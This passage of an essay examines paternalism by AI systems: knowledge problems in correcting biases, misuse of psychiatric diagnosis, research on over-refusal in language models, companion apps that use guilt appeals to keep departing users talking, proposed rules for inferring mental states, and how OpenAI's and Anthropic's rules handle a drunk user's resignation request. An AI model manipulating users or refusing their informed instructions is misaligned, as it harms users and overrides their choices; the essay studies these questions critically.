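The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that a planner rarely knows enough to fill in such a formula. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they list what the planner would need to know, including people's true preferences, the size of each bias, what people already do to restrain themselves, and how one bias affects another.

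Correcting one bias can make a decision worse if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose a passenger would gain 3 from company at the bar and lose 2 from the late night. Anxiety about flights makes them count the loss double, as 4, but alcohol halves their estimate back to 2, so they correctly ask for the bar. A car that modelled the effect of alcohol perfectly but corrected for nothing else would put the loss at 4 and take them home, which is the worse choice.

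Robert Sugden doubts that there is a hidden rational agent whose wishes a planner could recover. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he also argues that economists usually write for an imaginary benevolent ruler, when they should propose arrangements that people could each accept from their own point of view. People who may want different things at different times have reason to want more opportunities, and few would hire a driver who could overrule them. But some people do want to be restrained, such as the Chennai rickshaw drivers who gave up income for an incentive to stay sober. Sugden can welcome that restraint because the drivers chose it themselves. His approach has much less to offer someone who is too ill to use an opportunity.

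Disabled people and psychiatric patients have argued from experience that others should be less ready to override their choices. Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, wrote in 1972 of "the dignity of risk". He argued that carers who remove every danger from someone's life also take away the ordinary experiences through which people learn and earn respect. Many campaigners add that once someone has a psychiatric diagnosis, other people stop believing what they say, including what they say about the diagnosis. These objections apply to soft paternalism as much as to hard paternalism, because soft paternalists and their critics can agree that only involuntary choices may be overridden and still disagree about whose choices are involuntary.

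Powerful people have used diagnoses of mental illness to dismiss what others wanted. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed mental illness that made enslaved people run away. Soviet psychiatrists confined dissidents in hospitals after diagnosing them with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose symptoms could include a stubborn wish to reform society. In both cases refusal was treated as a symptom, so refusing more firmly counted as further evidence of illness.

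In the year to March 2023, NHS figures for England showed about 228 detentions under the Mental Health Act for every 100,000 Black people and 64 for every 100,000 white people. Differences in illness, poverty and access to earlier treatment could explain part of the gap, so the figures alone don't show how much assessors' prejudice contributes. Money can also distort these judgements. From 2008 to 2021, a California court kept Britney Spears under a conservatorship that gave others control over her finances and personal life. During those years she recorded albums and performed a long Las Vegas residency, while her estate paid the people who controlled it and their lawyers.

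### When the interferer is software

A doctor who is too quick to judge patients incapable harms only their own patients, and another doctor may be more careful. An AI company can change how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. If a chatbot with 500 million weekly users wrongly treats one in a thousand of them as confused, that affects half a million people. The same model is likely to repeat the mistake if asked for a second opinion.

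Chatbot users also have fewer ways to object. A patient in England can take a dispute about capacity to a court, which has to give reasons. A chatbot user may not know the software has assessed them at all. Allan Brooks did know that something had gone badly wrong, but he got little help when he complained to OpenAI.

A company often has a financial interest in how its software interprets what users want. It earns more if the software treats a request to cancel a subscription as a passing mood and a purchase at two in the morning as a considered decision. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. The apps answered about two in five with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies led people to write up to 14 times as much after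 saying goodbye, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A company could describe the same replies as a way to check that a lonely user really wanted to leave.

Software can also weaken people's judgement by supplying its own on request. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. This use grew between 2023 and 2026 in two public collections with 68,000 prompts. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom hadn't realised how often they used models this way and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Answering such questions isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because the user consents, but refusing to answer so that users learn to decide for themselves would be.

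### How users react to protection

Most research on excessive caution in language models concerns requests that only look dangerous. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Companies have since greatly reduced such errors, but it is harder to judge what a person wants than to recognize that a word like "kill" is harmless in context.

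How a system refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Replies that gave general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made hardly any difference. People dislike a refusal whether or not there was a good reason for it, so their annoyance is poor evidence that a protective measure was wrong.

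OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows the trade-off in practice. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the GPT-5 update that improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Around the same time, ChatGPT began switching emotional conversations to a different model, sometimes mid-chat, and many users complained that OpenAI was treating them like patients. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that October that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems, and that OpenAI would relax them. These complaints came from people who were well enough to make them, and nobody has published a study of what users in crisis thought of the same measures after they recovered.

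### Rules for inferring states of mind

A car can't protect impaired passengers without collecting evidence about their minds that they may have good reason to keep private. The legal protection for such evidence often depends on where it comes from. California, for example, gives special protection to measurements of the nervous system, but its definition of neural data excludes anything software infers from other sources, such as speech.

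*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) proposes rules that would apply under the same conditions whatever the data source. Technology must produce a label, score or other representation that can be linked to a particular person, and someone must treat it as evidence about a mental characteristic. This includes claims about whether someone is in control of their choices, so the rules would cover a car's label "this passenger's judgement is impaired" whether it was based on breath, speech or driving history. They would still apply if the label were called a "risk score".

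A label is not authoritative just because the rules cover it. Horiuchi wants people to be able to contest an inference without conceding that it reflects anything real, and the evidence for many such inferences is weak. In a study Horiuchi cites, language models estimated personality from people's old Facebook posts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation in those answers.

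Horiuchi separates two ways such systems can do harm. An institution may rely on a wrong inference (the "error pathway"), or someone may use a correct one to expose or exploit the person (the "success pathway"). As a car gets better at recognising drunk passengers, it will mistake sober passengers for drunk ones less often, but its data will also become more valuable to an online casino. Improving accuracy therefore can't replace limits on who sees the result and what they use it for.

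The scheme uses seven questions to sort practices into three tiers of duties and a category that is prohibited unless a narrow exception applies. The questions include whether the inference is hidden from the person, whether it affects a major decision such as employment, whether the person could refuse without serious disadvantage, and whether a mistake could do serious harm that is hard to undo. For the car, the scheme would give roughly these results.

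| What the car does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Measures breath alcohol without drawing any conclusion about the mind | Outside the rules |
| Labels the passenger's judgement as impaired and mentions the flight | Lowest tier, or the middle tier if it monitors the passenger continuously |
| Sends the label to a remote worker, who decides whether to refuse | Highest tier if a wrong refusal could do serious, lasting harm |
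| Refuses and drives the passenger home on the strength of the label alone | Presumptively prohibited without the passenger's authorisation |
| Concludes that the passenger is delirious and drives to a hospital | Allowed, if at all, only under the emergency exception |

The fourth row is what Horiuchi calls a non-consensual closed loop, in which a system infers a mental state and acts on it without an independent human decision. The prohibition covers only interventions that could substantially constrain or redirect someone's body, treatment, communication or consequential choices, so it does not cover a change of wording or an ordinary safety alert. In an emergency, the system may act first if it keeps the intervention short, documents it and promptly submits it to an independent authority that can stop it.

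A passenger could authorise the car in advance, but Horiuchi requires an authorisation to be specific and revocable. Someone who tells the car at six o'clock not to take them to the bar at midnight wants an instruction they can't revoke at midnight. A short delay before a cancellation takes effect might satisfy both aims, though a strict regulator could see the delay as a refusal to let the person withdraw.

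Horiuchi thinks the best alternative is to regulate harmful activities such as manipulation directly, without a special category for inferences about minds. Horiuchi replies that a car company could pass the label "often impaired" to an insurer long before anyone commits an identifiable wrong, and that rules about records, transfers and corrections would apply at that stage. Horiuchi concedes that the tiers and thresholds are a provisional legal design not based on data. Regulators would have to find out in practice whether the scheme stops abuse or mainly produces paperwork.

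### Two companies' rules

For now, the companies that build AI systems mostly decide for themselves how protective those systems should be. OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which it greatly expanded in January 2026.

The first general principle of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The 2026 version has five core values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The change could matter for an intoxicated user, who may have less of that ability than usual even when nobody is interfering with them.

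*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

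The new rules on context apply the same idea to memory. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. Preferences inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A car that kept treating a passenger's new address as a mistake would break this rule.

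Anthropic gives its models more considerations to weigh and fewer fixed answers. Its constitution asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a real drawback and asks Claude to consider people's vulnerability. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI emphasizes rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks that OpenAI's revision may have widened this difference.

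Suppose an adult writes to an AI agent with access to their email at one in the morning. The message is full of typos and mentions a second bottle of wine. The user asks the agent to write a resignation letter and send it to their boss immediately. Resigning is legal and mainly affects the user, but it may be hard to undo.

Both sets of rules favour checking first. OpenAI's example of the angry email is close to this case, and sending the letter could have serious consequences. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the reply that would be best overall. Many of those people would be grateful for an offer to write the letter now and send it at nine, and the others would lose only a few seconds. The offer would therefore probably pass Camerer and colleagues' test.

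The user then replies: "I know I'm drunk. I decided this last week. Send it." Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should probably send the letter, because the user has heard the concern and given an explicit instruction, and a prediction that they will regret it doesn't count as their decision. Anthropic's preference for autonomy also favors sending it, but its rules leave Claude more room to hesitate if other signs suggest that the user is vulnerable, such as earlier messages about feeling worthless. That flexibility would help a user in a depressive crisis, but it would also let the model refuse someone who is merely drunk and sad, and make the agent's behavior harder for users to predict.

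The reply matters under Feinberg's test because a choice made sober last week doesn't become involuntary when the person carries it out drunk. But the agent can't check that the user decided last week. Neither company says how much evidence of drunkenness is enough or what would rebut it, so the model has to make the judgement that soft paternalism depends on.

These are readings of the companies' intentions, and their models may behave differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The companies write the rules in their own interest as well as their users'. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, one aim is to maintain the company's "license to operate". A company that fears lawsuits over users' deaths, or the loss of users who dislike warnings, could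 decide the hard cases to protect itself and describe the result as care or respect.

### Judging an assistant by its role

All of these rules ask a system to serve what a particular person wants or would want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system with a wide range of tasks should instead meet the norms of its social role, which for a general-purpose chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. In their view, the people affected by the role should negotiate and agree on those norms. They reject preferences as the final standard because people construct them from reasons and values as they go along, so preferences change over time, depend on context and are often incomplete.

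Bartenders and taxi drivers deal with drunk customers without needing a theory of their true preferences. In many places the law forbids a bartender to serve someone who is visibly drunk, whatever the customer would want on reflection. A taxi driver will usually take the same customer to another bar without asking whether it is wise, but will stop if the customer is about to be sick and call an ambulance if they don't wake up. A self-driving car that followed the taxi driver's norms would handle drunk, nauseous and unconscious passengers reasonably well, and would need to infer much less about their minds than a car that tried to maximise their hidden reward function.

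The rule that bartenders should refuse drunk customers exists partly for the customers' own good, so the paternalism comes from the people who wrote the rule rather than from the bartender. The bartender still has to judge who is visibly drunk. Some roles leave the whole problem with the person doing the job. A good nurse has to judge whether a confused patient can refuse treatment, and if a good assistant is one who cares about a user's wellbeing, a company can justify almost any amount of interference as what a good assistant would do.

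The move still has advantages. Passengers can read a public norm before they get in, compare it with another company's, and complain when a car breaks it, none of which is possible with a private estimate of what they really want. A public norm also applies to everyone in the role, so a company would find it harder to be strict with refusals and lenient with purchases. These advantages depend on who takes part in the negotiation. Such norms would most often restrain people with dementia, psychosis or an addiction, whom the other parties are also most likely to consider unfit to negotiate.

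Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires a lack of consent to the interference, so it no longer applies if the people under a norm have actually agreed to it. A passenger comes close to such agreement by choosing a cautious car while sober, when a more obedient one was available at the same price, but not by tapping "accept" on forty pages of terms.
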